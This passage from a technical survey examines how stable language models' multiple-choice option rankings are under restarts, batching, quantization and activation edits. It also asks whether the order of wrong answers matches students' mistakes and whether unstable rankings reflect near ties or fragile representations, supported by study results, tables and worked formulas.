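*Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) shows how much the length of the answer matters. Changing only the order in which a server received 3,380 requests altered 29% of the replies from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The new order changed whether the answer was correct for about 6% of difficult maths problems but only 0.3% to 0.4% of MMLU questions, for which the model also wrote out its answers.

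### The floor for a single scoring pass

Decision models provide a closer comparison with letter scoring because they return a probability for every listed option in one pass, without writing any text. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested two of them on 2,400 decisions. They changed the conditions around the model and counted how many top answers changed:

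| Difference between the two runs | 9-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit | 20 | 22 |
| Batch size of 1 or 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Different kernel for some layers | 10 | 14 |
| Different serving software, 16-bit | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |

vLLM and llama.cpp are programs for running models. The largest number, 22, is 0.92% of the decisions. Quantization changed between 21 and 139 decisions, so the mildest form changed about as many as restarting a 4-bit model did.

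Logits can change a lot even when few top answers flip. After a restart of the 16-bit 27-billion-parameter model, just four top answers changed, but only 6.7% of the records had exactly the same logits. In an earlier check, restarting an 8-bit model changed one logit by 0.94, more than nine times the gap between oxygen and carbon dioxide in the running example. Blagojevich and Sunderland did not count changes below the top answer, but they released the output for every record, so someone could calculate a floor for the lower ranks without running the models again.

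Numerical precision also affects this floor. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 small text classifiers and varied how they were run. Repeating a run under identical conditions reproduced the logits exactly. Changing only the batch shape changed no top answers in 32-bit arithmetic, but in bfloat16 it shifted probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points. The top answers changed mostly where the leading options were nearly tied.

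The load on a server can have a similar effect, because it determines which requests share a batch. *Flide* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents software for decision models with an optional mode that keeps answers identical under any load. According to Blagojevich and Sunderland, Li and colleagues found that raising the number of simultaneous users from one to 64 changed up to 3.2% of the answers in vLLM.

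### Repeated calls to a hosted model

Researchers have less control over a model that they can reach only through a company's servers. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, tested Jev, a commercial decision model, on four-option questions. They sent each question four times without any change, and separately in four cyclic option orders. These are the shares of questions whose top answer changed at least once:

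| Questions | Four identical calls | Four option orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1,987 on cybersecurity | 9.2% | 37.4% |
| 1,273 on biology | 2.4% | 10.6% |

About a quarter of the apparent sensitivity to option order was therefore present without any reordering. The 9.2% isn't directly comparable with the restart figures above, because it counts a difference in any of the six pairs formed by four calls.

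Averaging the probabilities over the four option orders raised accuracy on the cybersecurity questions by 3.8 points. Averaging over four identical calls used the same amount of compute but raised accuracy by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. The improvement came from cancelling the effects of option order rather than from reducing random variation.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) also studied Jev in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* For 39.5% of items, three identical calls did not all return the same probabilities. This figure is higher partly because it counts any change in the probabilities, even if the top answer stayed the same.

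Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, which makes it a poor source of full rankings. In the running example, 0.959, 0.019, 0.018 and 0.004 would become 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.00, so oxygen and carbon dioxide would tie. In a pilot by Rajput and colleagues, a third of the returned probabilities were exactly zero.

Their study also offers a way to separate a real shift from noise. They wanted to know whether adding an option changed the log odds between two others, so they ran each list of options twice. Let ΔL be the change in log odds between the two lists, and let n₁ and n₂ be the differences between the repeats of each list. They calculate

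y = (ΔL)² − (n₁² + n₂²)/2.

Noise inflates the average of (ΔL)² by the sum of the two lists' noise variances. The difference between two repeats of the same list contains two draws of that list's noise, so half its average square equals the list's noise variance. Subtracting this estimate for each list from the average of (ΔL)² leaves, on average, the square of the real shift.

The same formula works for an edit. Suppose the gap between oxygen and carbon dioxide changes by 0.25, while repeats differ by 0.2 without the edit and 0.1 with it. Then y is 0.0625 − 0.025 = 0.0375, and its square root gives a shift of about 0.19. A single value of y can be negative, so researchers should average over many questions before taking the square root.

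Adding an unrelated option that received at most 0.1% of the probability still shifted the log odds by 0.20 to 0.23 after correcting for noise. The noise in the same comparisons was 0.15 to 0.17, so ignoring it would have overstated the effect considerably.

### A zero floor in Sirius-Tiamat

In some setups, rerunning the model without an edit causes no measurable change in its top answers. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, reran Laya, a decision model with 421 million parameters, in 32-bit arithmetic with different batch sizes and with the questions in reverse order. None of the 2,294 top answers changed, and no more than 0.0001 of the probability moved between options on any question. All the runs used the same GPU and software, so reruns could vary more elsewhere.

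Switching to bfloat16 changed the top answer on 21 questions, 18 of them among 800 from public benchmarks unlike the model's training data. The median margin on those 800 questions was 0.7, compared with 5.7 on the 1,221 questions that resembled the training data. A floor measured on easy questions can therefore be too low for hard ones.

Khan and Tiwari also tested whether the flip rate roughly equals the total variation, as *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* had found. For Laya, the median ratio of flip rate to total variation was 0.92 when they rounded the weights and used questions like those in training. It was 0.07 when they deleted layers. On the public benchmark questions, the ratio for rounding rose to 1.83, probably because more of the answers were nearly tied.

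Deleting the top eight of Laya's 28 layers moved 61% of the probability on average but changed only 2.4% of the top answers. The shortened model was much less confident. Multiplying all its logits by one constant largely restored the match between confidence and accuracy. Much of the change was therefore a rescaling, which can't reorder the options.

### The control runs an experiment needs

Before measuring how often answers reorder with no edit, researchers should check that the model receives the same tokens in every run. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 includes the current date, so running an experiment over two days created differences between chips that looked like hardware noise. Padding, which fills shorter prompts to a common length, can also change the input. In Kasa and colleagues' GPT-2 classifiers, padding shifted the position number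 of every real token and changed the top answer in about one in five comparisons.

The next step is to repeat the unedited run at least three times, restarting the software and shuffling the questions between runs, and to compare every pair of runs. A single pair can be misleading. Between pairs of Rane's three restarts, 25 to 62 questions changed between right and wrong, and a test based on the pair with the fewest changes wrongly rejected an unchanged setup. Blagojevich and Sunderland started their 4-bit 27-billion-parameter model three times and found 4, 22 and 22 flips between the pairs.

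Special kernels that always add numbers in the same order can remove this noise. In Rane's experiment, the text was identical after every restart and reordering with these kernels, and the model ran about 4% slower. Any remaining change then comes from the edit. But a swap between options 0.001 apart still means little, because a different chip might have put them in the opposite order before the edit.

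If the repeats differ, their logits give a standard deviation *s* for each gap. If the noise is roughly Gaussian, a run reverses the true order with probability p = Φ(−gap/*s*), and two unedited runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). For a gap of 0.1 and *s* = 0.05, the probability of disagreement is 4.4%. Three runs give only a rough estimate of *s*, so it helps to pool estimates from similar questions.

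Two more controls test the edit itself. The first is a zero-size edit, which runs all the editing code but adds a vector of zeros. It should change the ranking no more often than an ordinary repeat. If it changes the ranking more often, the editing code is probably affecting the calculation in some other way, for example by switching to a different kernel or number format.

Rounding can also erase a very small edit. Adding 0.003 to a bfloat16 coordinate of 1.0 leaves it at 1.0, as in the sum above. Researchers should therefore measure the difference between the stored hidden states before and after the edit, instead of assuming the whole vector took effect.

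The second control is a random edit of the same length, at the same layer and position, repeated in several directions. It shows how much reordering any disturbance of that size would cause. Since plain random directions had less effect in GPT-2 than directions resembling real hidden states, a good experiment includes both kinds.

With invented numbers, the results for a steering vector might look like this:

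| Run compared with the original | Questions with a swap below the top answer | Excess over the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited repeat | 2% | – |
| Zero-size edit | 2% | 0 points |
| Random edit of equal length | 5% | 3 points |
| Steering vector | 9% | 7 points |

The steering vector causes 7 points more reordering than the noise floor and 4 points more than a random edit. The 4-point difference is the evidence that the vector's direction matters. Researchers should calculate both differences question by question and report an interval for each, because the noise floor is itself an estimate.

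All the runs should use the same software and precision, since the effects of separate changes don't simply add up. When Blagojevich and Sunderland compared the 8-bit version of the smaller model with the 16-bit version in the same software, 51 top answers differed. When they compared it with the 16-bit version in different software, so that both precision and software changed, only 47 differed.

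## Does the order of the wrong answers carry information?

If the order of the wrong answers is arbitrary, an edit that rearranges them destroys no information. A model might rank oxygen second on the atmosphere question because people often make that mistake, or only because oxygen is option A. To find out whether the order carries information, researchers have compared models' preferences among wrong answers with students' mistakes, and tested whether a model's wrong answers indicate how capable it is.

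### Do models and students favour the same wrong answers?

In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) compared a model's probabilities for the three wrong options in four-option questions with the shares of students who chose them. They used 3,202 questions from six subjects, each question answered by at least 50 students, and scored the options both by letter and by text.

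For five models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.28 to 0.37 with letter scoring and 0.13 to 0.18 with text scoring. Kendall's tau over the wrong options was 0.24 to 0.32 with letter scoring and 0.13 to 0.16 with text scoring. Ignoring ties, the letter-scoring tau means that the models ordered 62% to 66% of pairs as the students did, compared with 50% for guessing, so the order of the wrong answers carries some information about people.

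Liu and colleagues suggest that letter scoring works better because the model sees all the options together, as students do. They don't mention changing the order of the options, so the model's preference for certain slots may have affected the results. This preference would usually weaken the match with students' answers, but could strengthen it if students preferred the same slots.

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, reached a more negative conclusion after testing 18 models on 549 questions from a US national school assessment and 504 reading questions from Cambridge English exams. They scored the options by letter and averaged the probabilities over the four cyclic orders, which removes most of the slot preference. Large models put almost all the probability on one option, so the researchers divided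 the logits by a constant, called a temperature, to make the probabilities less extreme. For each model and group of questions, they chose the temperature that made the probabilities best match the students' answers.

They measured the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and the students' choices over all four options. Their baseline gives the correct answer the same high probability on every question and splits the rest equally among the wrong options. Only a few very large models did significantly better than this baseline, and only on the Cambridge questions for intermediate learners.

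### How both results can be true

Both studies used models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain the difference. The measures probably do. Taking the students' choices as the reference, the KL divergence over all the options is

KL(right or wrong) + (share of students who were wrong) × KL(among the wrong options).

The first term compares the model's probability for the correct answer with the share of students who chose it. The second compares how the model and the students divide the remainder among the wrong answers.

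A model can rank the wrong options correctly and still do badly on this measure. Suppose the students who make a mistake choose the three wrong options in shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. A model that divides its remaining probability 80%, 15% and 5% has the right order, with a tau of 1, but its KL divergence among the wrong options is 0.25. An equal split doesn't rank the options, yet its divergence is only 0.07. A temperature can correct this kind of exaggeration on average, but the same temperature applies to every question in the group.

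The baseline also has an advantage in the first term, because it always favours the correct answer and the models sometimes don't. Säuberli and colleagues conclude that the models are poor at predicting which wrong options people choose. That is plausible for the largest models, which answered most questions correctly, but a small model could score worse than the baseline only because it often favours a wrong answer.

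The two results are therefore compatible. The order of the wrong options matches students' choices better than chance, but the match is too weak, and the probabilities too poorly scaled, to predict what share of students chose each option.

### Have newer models changed this?

In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) reused the Cambridge questions to test 42 models, including GPT-5.5. Each model answered every question under four prompts, one that gave it no role and three that told it to act as a weak, average or good student. They then pooled the answers and counted how often each wrong option appeared.

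On 502 questions, these counts correlated at 0.315 with the shares of students who chose each wrong option. Within a question, the average rank correlation over the three wrong options was 0.269, close to the results from 2025. Some wrong options attract mainly weak students, while others also attract strong ones. The models' pooled answers didn't reproduce this pattern, correlating with it at only 0.086.

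These figures reflect differences between models more than the preferences of any one model. GPT-5.5 answered 96% of the questions correctly, so weaker models must have given most of the wrong answers. The counts also come from written answers, which don't show how each model ranked the options it didn't choose.

In *FoundationalASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) asked four open models which wrong answer students choose most often, and which least often, on 236 maths questions. The best model named the most common mistake on 48% of the questions, compared with 36% for guessing. Three of the four did worse than guessing on the least common mistake, and the worst was right 21% of the time. If option probabilities have the same weakness, the order near the bottom of the ranking contains less information about people than the order near the top. This would need a separate test,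 because asking a model directly isn't the same as ranking the options by their logits.

Simulated classes give a similar picture. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) had open models play students of different abilities on 631 maths questions. The share of simulated students who answered correctly predicted the real share well, with a correlation of up to 0.82 when the researchers combined several models. The most popular wrong answer was much harder to predict:

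| Study | Source of the models' favourite wrong option | Match with students' favourite | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, by letter | One model's answer when it is wrong | 49% to 59% | 33% |
| Liu and colleagues, by text | One model's answer when it is wrong | 39% to 44% | 33% |
| Chen and colleagues | Most frequent wrong answer across 42 models | 54% | 35% |
| Worden and colleagues | Direct prediction | 36% to 48% | 36% |
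| *Take Out Your Calculators* | Most frequent wrong answer in a simulated class | 31% to 47% | 25% to 33% |

The chance level in the last row is 25% to 33%, because the guess is among only the three or four wrong options. The paper compares its results with 20% to 25%, which incorrectly includes the correct answer among the possible guesses. Measured against the higher chance level, the weakest simulated classes did little or no better than guessing.

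Models can choose a particular wrong answer when the prompt describes the mistake. Yeltekin and Bauer (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, told 13 models which misconception to adopt on 60 programming questions. Claude Opus 5 picked the matching answer on 96.7% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 95.0%. Half the questions were true or false, so on those a model only had to avoid the correct answer. Even that was hard for some models. Qwen3-coder, a 30-billion-parameter programming model, gave the correct answer 53% of the time.

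In the study by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, telling a model to act as a weak or good student changed accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average. A model may therefore be able to reproduce a mistake that the prompt describes, even if it would not rank that mistake highly without the description.

A model may also consistently prefer a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to human misconceptions. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) compared models with 267 first-year physics students. On one question, GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer in 97% of runs because of a quirk in the translation, while 87% of the students answered correctly.

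### What wrong answers reveal about a model

The order could be unlike any human pattern and still contain information about the model. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, collected the option probabilities of 189 models on 31,554 questions. They adapted a method from educational testing in which the appeal of each option depends on the ability of the person taking the test. Leaving out a part that covers guessing on hard questions, the logit of option *k* is

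z_k = s · (a_k θ + c_k + d_k).

Here θ is the model's ability, c_k is the option's basic appeal, and a_k measures how that appeal changes with ability. d_k is the model's slot preference, and s controls how confident the model is without changing the order. This resembles the earlier sum of a content score and a slot score, except that the content score now varies with ability. Two wrong options can therefore change places as ability rises, so their order gives some information about the model's ability.

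The researchers used Fisher information to measure how precisely a model's answers indicate its ability. Recording which wrong option a model chose, instead of only whether it was right, increased this information by 101% on average. Doubling the information reduces the standard error of an ability estimate by about 30%. Estimates based only on the questions a model got wrong ranked the models almost as the full data did, with a rank correlation of 0.943. This correlation may overstate how much the choice of wrong option adds, because which questions a model missed also indicates its ability.

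Both results concern only the top answer, so they don't show how much information remains in the order of the other options when the top answer is correct.

The full probabilities were useful only after the researchers separated ability from confidence, slot preference and guessing. For 48 models, they compared the ability estimates with ratings from a public website where people vote for the better of two replies. The rank correlation was 0.920 for the full method and 0.866 for plain accuracy, which uses only the top answer. The full method's correlation fell to 0.766 when they fitted the same probabilities without the terms for confidence, slot preference and guessing.

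### Simulated customers and blank lines

Some researchers use the option probabilities as data. In a choice experiment, people choose between products that differ in price and features, and the researcher estimates from their choices how much each feature is worth to them. Marketing researchers now sometimes replace the people with a language model, and political scientists do the same in surveys.

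Mohammadi (2026), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, shows how much such results can depend on irrelevant details. The model chose between flight A, which cost $200 and took five hours, and flight B, which cost $350 and took two. Two changes to the text after the question had these effects on the probability of choosing the cheaper flight:

| Model | Change to the prompt | Before | After | Change in the logit gap | Likelier answer |
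|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | Five blank lines | 0.915 | 0.593 | −2.00 | Stays A |
| Muse Glimmer | Four invisible characters | 0.438 | 0.531 | +0.37 | Changes from B to A |

The blank lines changed the gap more than five times as much as the invisible characters did, but only the invisible characters changed which answer was likelier. A researcher who recorded only the likelier answer would see no change in Gemma when the blank lines were added. If the researcher drew 1,000 simulated customers from Gemma's probabilities, about 915 would choose the cheaper flight without the blank lines and about 593 with them.

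Mohammadi selected these two cases as illustrations, so they aren't typical. In a broader test, the direction of an effect also depended on the wording. With the original prompt, writing "costs only $200" made Muse Glimmer more likely to choose the cheaper flight. But across 1,024 versions of the question, the word "only" raised that probability in 347, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248.

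Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal the problem, because each answer comes from the same distribution until the text changes.

These experiments edited the prompt rather than the activations, and they used only two options, so there was no order to compare below the top answer. But an activation edit that moved the logit gap by 2.00 would distort a simulated survey as much as a prompt edit that moved it by the same amount.

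### When is a swap harmless?

Reordering below the top answer does not affect a benchmark score or an automatic classification. A simulated survey uses all the probabilities, but a swap between two unlikely options usually matters little. If oxygen and carbon dioxide exchange their probabilities of 0.019 and 0.018, each option's expected count among 1,000 simulated respondents changes by about one. A large movement of probability distorts the survey results, whether or not the order changes.

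Predicting students' mistakes is different because the correct answer is already known, so the order of the wrong options is the entire result. Swapping oxygen and carbon dioxide would change which misconception a teacher prepares for, even though the two options together have only 3.7% of the probability. Little is lost if the options were nearly tied, since the model's output then gave little reason to prefer either. Even without a swap, the wrong option that models rate most probable often differs from the one students choose most.

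Swapping two options can change which ones make a shortlist. If a program keeps the best two options for the atmosphere question, the swap replaces oxygen with carbon dioxide. If it keeps three, the swap has no effect unless a later step uses the order. The shortlist matters in Runoff, the two-stage method described earlier, because an option that misses the final can't win. Even a change in first place can be harmless if both options lead to the same result, as when compressed reward models selected a different solution with the same final answer.

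Unlikely options matter more when the top answer is no longer available. Suppose the four options are products and the favourite sells out. If the gaps between the other three logits stay the same, their probabilities grow from 0.019, 0.018 and 0.004 to about 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10. Swapping the first and last of these would then move 38% of the probability, up from 1.5% before the favourite sold out. The gaps may change, though, since Rajput and colleagues found that even adding an irrelevant option shifted them.

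## Is an unstable order a sign of fragile representations?

On the fragility reading, even a harmless swap can be a sign of a weak representation. If small disturbances keep swapping oxygen and carbon dioxide, the model may have only weak information about which answer is more plausible. On the near-tie reading, the two logits just happen to be close, so any disturbance can swap them, and observing the swap adds no information beyond the size of the gap.

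### A small gap or a strong response

Both readings fit the formula for the chance of a swap, Φ(−gap/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the change in the gap. The earlier examples used one σ for every question, but σ can vary. If noise with standard deviation *s* enters each coordinate of a hidden state, then to first order

σ_q = s · ||g_q||,

where g_q is the gradient of the gap on question *q*. In the middle layers this gradient depends on the question, so the same noise can disturb some questions more than others.

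Suppose σ is 0.3 on the atmosphere question, where oxygen leads carbon dioxide by 0.1. On another question, the gap is 1.0 and σ is 3.0. Both pairs swap in 37% of runs, although the atmosphere question has a near tie and the other question responds ten times as strongly to the same noise. Because the swap rates are the same, we can tell the two cases apart only by measuring the spread of the gap over many runs.

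The readings overlap because weak knowledge can produce a small gap. They differ on whether instability provides any information that the gap does not.

| Test | Near ties alone | Fragile representations |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise on the same question | Unstable again if the gap is still small | Unstable again, even compared with questions that have the same gap |
| Another model | Unstable if its gap is small too | Possibly unstable at any gap, if the fact is hard to learn |
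| Wrong answers | Instability adds nothing to the gap | Unstable answers are wrong more often at the same gap |
| Wide gaps | Almost no swaps | Repeated swaps on some questions |

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) applies the near-tie interpretation to quantized AI agents that choose which software tool to call. If quantization adds random noise to the margin, it should mostly change close decisions, and the new choice should be the old runner-up. The agents' failures after quantization correlated at 0.97 with their failures before it, and only 0.18% were new.

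*Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) builds on the idea that instability is a sign of fragile representations. For each token of an answer, the method shifts the final hidden state in growing steps to make the token the model chose less likely. It then adjusts the model's confidence based on how stable the prediction is.

A push that late can't separate the two readings. If it comes after the final normalization, its direction is μ − w_t, where w_t is the chosen token's column of the output matrix and μ is the average column, weighted by probability. The new logits can then be calculated from the old logits and the output matrix, without running the model again. The same objection applies to the Token Constraint Bound, which Liu and colleagues present as distinct from confidence, because its formula contains the probabilities and the columns but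 not the hidden state. Such measures may still be useful, but they describe the output layer. Testing how earlier layers respond requires disturbing the activations before they reach those layers.

### Fresh noise on the same questions

In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) tested whether the same questions stay unstable when the model's weights change. They gave 1,200 four-option questions, 300 from each of four benchmarks, to Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B in eight option orders. A question's flip share is the share of pairs of orders in which the model chose different options, so it measures only how sensitive the top answer is to option order.

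The researchers then repeated the test on copies of the models with rounded weights or with Gaussian noise in the weights. The noise matched the error of 4-bit rounding, which is about a ninth of the typical size of a weight. In two copies of the 0.6B model with independent noise of this strength, the flip shares correlated at only 0.15. These are the correlations with the 16-bit originals, whose accuracy was 49.4% and 67.4%:

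| Copy | 0.6B: accuracy | 0.6B: correlation | 1.7B: accuracy | 1.7B: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 48.7% | 0.95 | 67.0% | 0.97 |
| Noise, first draw | 38.6% | 0.34 | 50.0% | 0.50 |
| 4-bit | 35.1% | 0.20 | 61.8% | 0.64 |
| Noise, second draw | 33.4% | 0.15 | – | – |
| 3-bit | 25.4% | 0.03 | 26.6% | 0.11 |

Khan and colleagues conclude that each perturbed copy has its own fragile questions, which counts against fragility as a fixed property of a question. The table suggests more narrowly that the fragile questions change when a perturbation lowers accuracy. In both models, the correlation falls as accuracy falls. The two noise draws reduced the 0.6B model's accuracy above chance by 44% and 66%, and in those copies at least 95% of the questions changed answer in one order or another. The 8-bit copies lost almost no accuracy and kept nearly the same fragile questions.

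Near ties alone could produce this pattern, because heavy damage changes the gaps. Suppose the gaps vary between questions with a standard deviation of 1, and each noisy copy adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. The gaps in two copies then correlate at 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so the questions close to a tie in one copy are mostly different from those in the other.

Slot preference probably contributed as well. The 4-bit copy of the 0.6B model chose A 78% of the time, and a copy that nearly always chooses A will change its answer whenever the options move, however wide the original's margin was. Among the questions with the widest margins in the original, the flip share rose from 0.00 to 0.51, compared with a rise from 0.02 to 0.17 in the 1.7B model.

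A low correlation between two single draws also leaves room for a lasting difference between questions. If single draws correlate at *r*, then two averages, each over *k* draws, correlate at

k · r / [1 + (k − 1) · r],

provided that the draws are interchangeable. With *r* = 0.15 and 20 draws in each average, the result is 0.78. One noisy copy is a poor guide to which questions are fragile, but 20 copies could be a good one.

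The damaged copies resemble each other more than the original's flip shares can account for. If the 4-bit copy and the first noisy copy of the 0.6B model resembled each other only through the original, their correlation should be about 0.20 × 0.34 = 0.07, but it was 0.31. For the 1.7B model, the expected correlation was 0.32 and the actual one was 0.48. The margin may explain this too. Between a quarter and a half of the questions never flipped in the originals, so they all have a flip share of zero even though their margins differ. Damage would separate the questions with narrow margins from those with wide ones.

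### Are the same questions unstable in different models?

In *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three models that answer questions about videos, using 500 questions from each of three benchmarks and ten option orders. They counted a question as unstable if the top answer changed in any order, which happened in 54% of cases. Whenever the same order occurred twice, the answers were identical, so numerical noise within a run didn't cause the instability.

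On the EgoSchema benchmark, 52.8% of the questions were unstable in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 40.8% in Qwen3-VL-8B. If instability in one model were unrelated to instability in the other, 21.5% of the questions would be unstable in both. In fact 32.0% were, which is 1.49 times as many, and another 29.6% were unstable in only one model. Across all pairs of models and benchmarks, the ratio of observed to expected overlap ranged from 1.12 to 1.49.

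The ratio looks small partly because it can't exceed 1 divided by the larger flip rate, which makes the maximum here 1.89. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), a study of models converted to run on small devices, points out this limit. Expressed as correlations, the results of Zhu and colleagues are about 0.2 to 0.4. Some instability therefore comes from the questions, and a large part is specific to each model.

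Instability shared across models doesn't show which reading is right, because a difficult question may produce small margins in every model. The margin from a single run predicted, with an AUROC of 0.831, which questions would flip, but Zhu and colleagues did not compare the models on questions with equal margins. When they removed the video, the share of unstable questions in Qwen3-VL rose from 50.3% to 79.9%. Missing evidence therefore makes answers less stable, but it would also shrink the margins.

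Models agree much more about which tasks are fragile than about which single questions are. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, damaged the weights of eight language models with up to 32 billion parameters. They added noise, set weights to zero, silenced neurons, removed layers and applied three compression methods, then measured accuracy on 16 short-answer tasks. Under the same random damage, the tasks' fragility correlated at 0.83 to 0.91 between models. The correlation fell to 0.095 under GPTQ, a quantization method, and the shared order did not extend to long answers.

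Tasks on which the undamaged model had a small average margin failed first, and the margin accounted for a median of 63% of the differences in fragility between tasks. Removing the margin's effect lowered the correlation between models from 0.946 to 0.678, while removing the effect of the original accuracy lowered it only to 0.921.

Wang and Bagci also found that a task's rate of decline was roughly inversely proportional to the square of its margin, so a task with twice the margin declined about a quarter as fast. They would expect this if survival depends on the ratio of the margin to the perturbation, which is the gap-to-noise ratio applied to a whole task, and if the strength of the damage grows with the perturbation's variance.

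For single questions, the agreement was only 0.17 to 0.33, close to the 0.15 from Khan and colleagues. Repeating the same kind of noise with a fresh sample gave hardly better agreement than switching to a different kind of damage. But when Wang and Bagci pooled the results from all four random kinds of damage, they could predict which facts compression would remove, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.71, as expected from the averaging formula.

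The correlations were still 0.51 to 0.63 with the margin and the answer's frequency in training text held constant. This is some of the better evidence that certain facts are weakly held in a way the margin doesn't measure. But the control is imperfect, because the margin compares the correct answer with only the best of a few wrong candidates, while a written answer competes with everything else the model could write. The margin also predicted survival poorly for single facts (0.09 to 0.13), so holding it constant had little effect on the correlations.

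In the same study, Wang and Bagci recalculated 13 published rankings of tasks by fragility. In nine of them, the gap between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed when they corrected for chance or compared tasks within one answer format. For example, longer prompts lowered Mistral-7B's score by 34.2 points on written maths problems and 20.3 points on MMLU, but guessing scores about 25% on MMLU and nothing on the maths problems. As a share of the score above chance, the loss was larger on MMLU (70%) than on maths (48%). Comparisons of option rankings need a similar correction when the number of options varies.

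### Does instability reveal errors that confidence misses?

If unstable answers rest on weak knowledge, they should be wrong more often than equally confident stable ones. Khan and T tested this by comparing an 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B, which answered the questions, with lower-bit copies. The entropy of the 8-bit copy's answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.682, and the best measure of disagreement between the copies reached 0.684. Adding disagreement to the confidence measures raised their AUROC by 0.009 in the 0.6B model and gave no clear gain in the 1.7B model.

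Adding random noise to the weights was about as informative as rounding them, so the result isn't specific to quantization. With 3-bit copies, more disagreement meant an answer was more likely to be correct, because those copies answered almost at random and disagreed most with the original model's confident answers, which were usually correct.

Reordering the options worked better, reaching 0.732 with a single extra run in which every option moved along by one letter. The near-tie explanation doesn't predict this gain, but the gain isn't necessarily evidence of fragile knowledge. A wide margin in a single ordering may come from the model's preference for a particular slot, which the extra run helps to expose.

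*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) gives the fragility reading more support. It tested groups of physics questions, each with four versions, and trained a probe on the hidden states to predict which groups were sensitive to the version. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.760 on new groups, versus 0.651 for a text-only classifier, and still reached 0.738 after the part that correctness explained was removed. But correctness is a cruder control than the margin, because two correct answers can have very different margins, and the hidden states may well encode that difference.

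### Hidden states that move while the answer stays

A model can also keep its answer while its hidden states change a lot. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, call this hidden instability. They altered the images in multiple-choice questions and measured how far the final layer's hidden states moved, as a percentage of the typical distance between unrelated images. These are the averages for Qwen3-VL-2B:

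| Change to the image | Movement of the hidden state | Top answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| Crop or padding | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| Scaling | 4.8% | 7.9% |
| Rotation | 8.8% | 12.2% |
| Text overlay | 77.7% | 19.2% |

The overlays were messages such as "Answer is X", where X was never the model's own answer. They moved the hidden states almost as far as switching to an unrelated image would, yet about four in five answers stayed the same. Wani and colleagues argue that these answers may have stayed the same by luck, and that another small change could alter them.

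Movement in the hidden state doesn't by itself show that the representation is fragile. An overlay adds content to the image, and a model that reads the overlay correctly should represent that content. Much of the movement may also have no effect on the order. Under letter scoring, the differences between the four output columns span only three directions, and only the part of a move within those directions can reorder the options. If a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates moves in a random direction, that part is typically about 2.7% of the move's length.

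The 77.7% is also the most dramatic of several measurements. It comes from hidden states recorded while the model wrote freely, so changes in wording contribute to it. When Wani and colleagues restricted the answer to the listed options, the average cosine similarity between the original and altered states rose from 0.820 to 0.963. Both averages include images whose answers changed and images whose answers stayed the same.

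Hidden states moved about nine times as far under overlays as under rotation, but only 1.6 times as many answers changed, so how far a state moves is only loosely connected to whether the answer flips. Movement towards a boundary plane would be a better warning sign. Wani and colleagues come closer to measuring this by treating a shrinking margin as a sign of instability, although a margin can also shrink because the model becomes less confident overall, as with entropy neurons.

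In Wani and colleagues' comparison of model sizes, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 65.4% between the 2B and 4B versions of Qwen3-VL, but the share of images on which at least one alteration changed the answer also rose, from 37.6% to 47.6%. The pattern was the same for Gemma 3. These results fit poorly with the simplest account of fragility, in which better knowledge makes answers more stable. Wani and colleagues infer that larger models have sharper but more fragile decision boundaries. Larger models may also be better at reading the overlays and so more likely to follow them.

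### Swaps that the gap doesn't explain

The margin confounds all these tests. When a question has a small margin, the model's answer is likely to be wrong and to flip under fresh noise or after a small change to the hidden state. The question is also likely to be difficult for other models. All these patterns can therefore appear even when the representations respond equally strongly.

In a rare case where training changed the margins, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give similar probabilities under different option orders. At the strongest setting, the training flattened the probabilities instead. The median margin fell from 0.83 to 0.60, and the share of unstable questions rose from 53.3% to 80.0%. This fits the near-tie reading, although the training will have changed more than the margins.

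To separate the readings, researchers need to compare questions with the same gap between the two options that swap. With a gap of 0.9 and σ = 0.3, two options should swap in about 1 run in 1,000. If they swap in 50 runs out of 1,000 on one question, the usual σ is too small to explain it. If the average gap hasn't shifted, σ on that question would have to be about 0.55. This excess is evidence for fragility because it shows that the model responds unusually strongly to the noise on that question.

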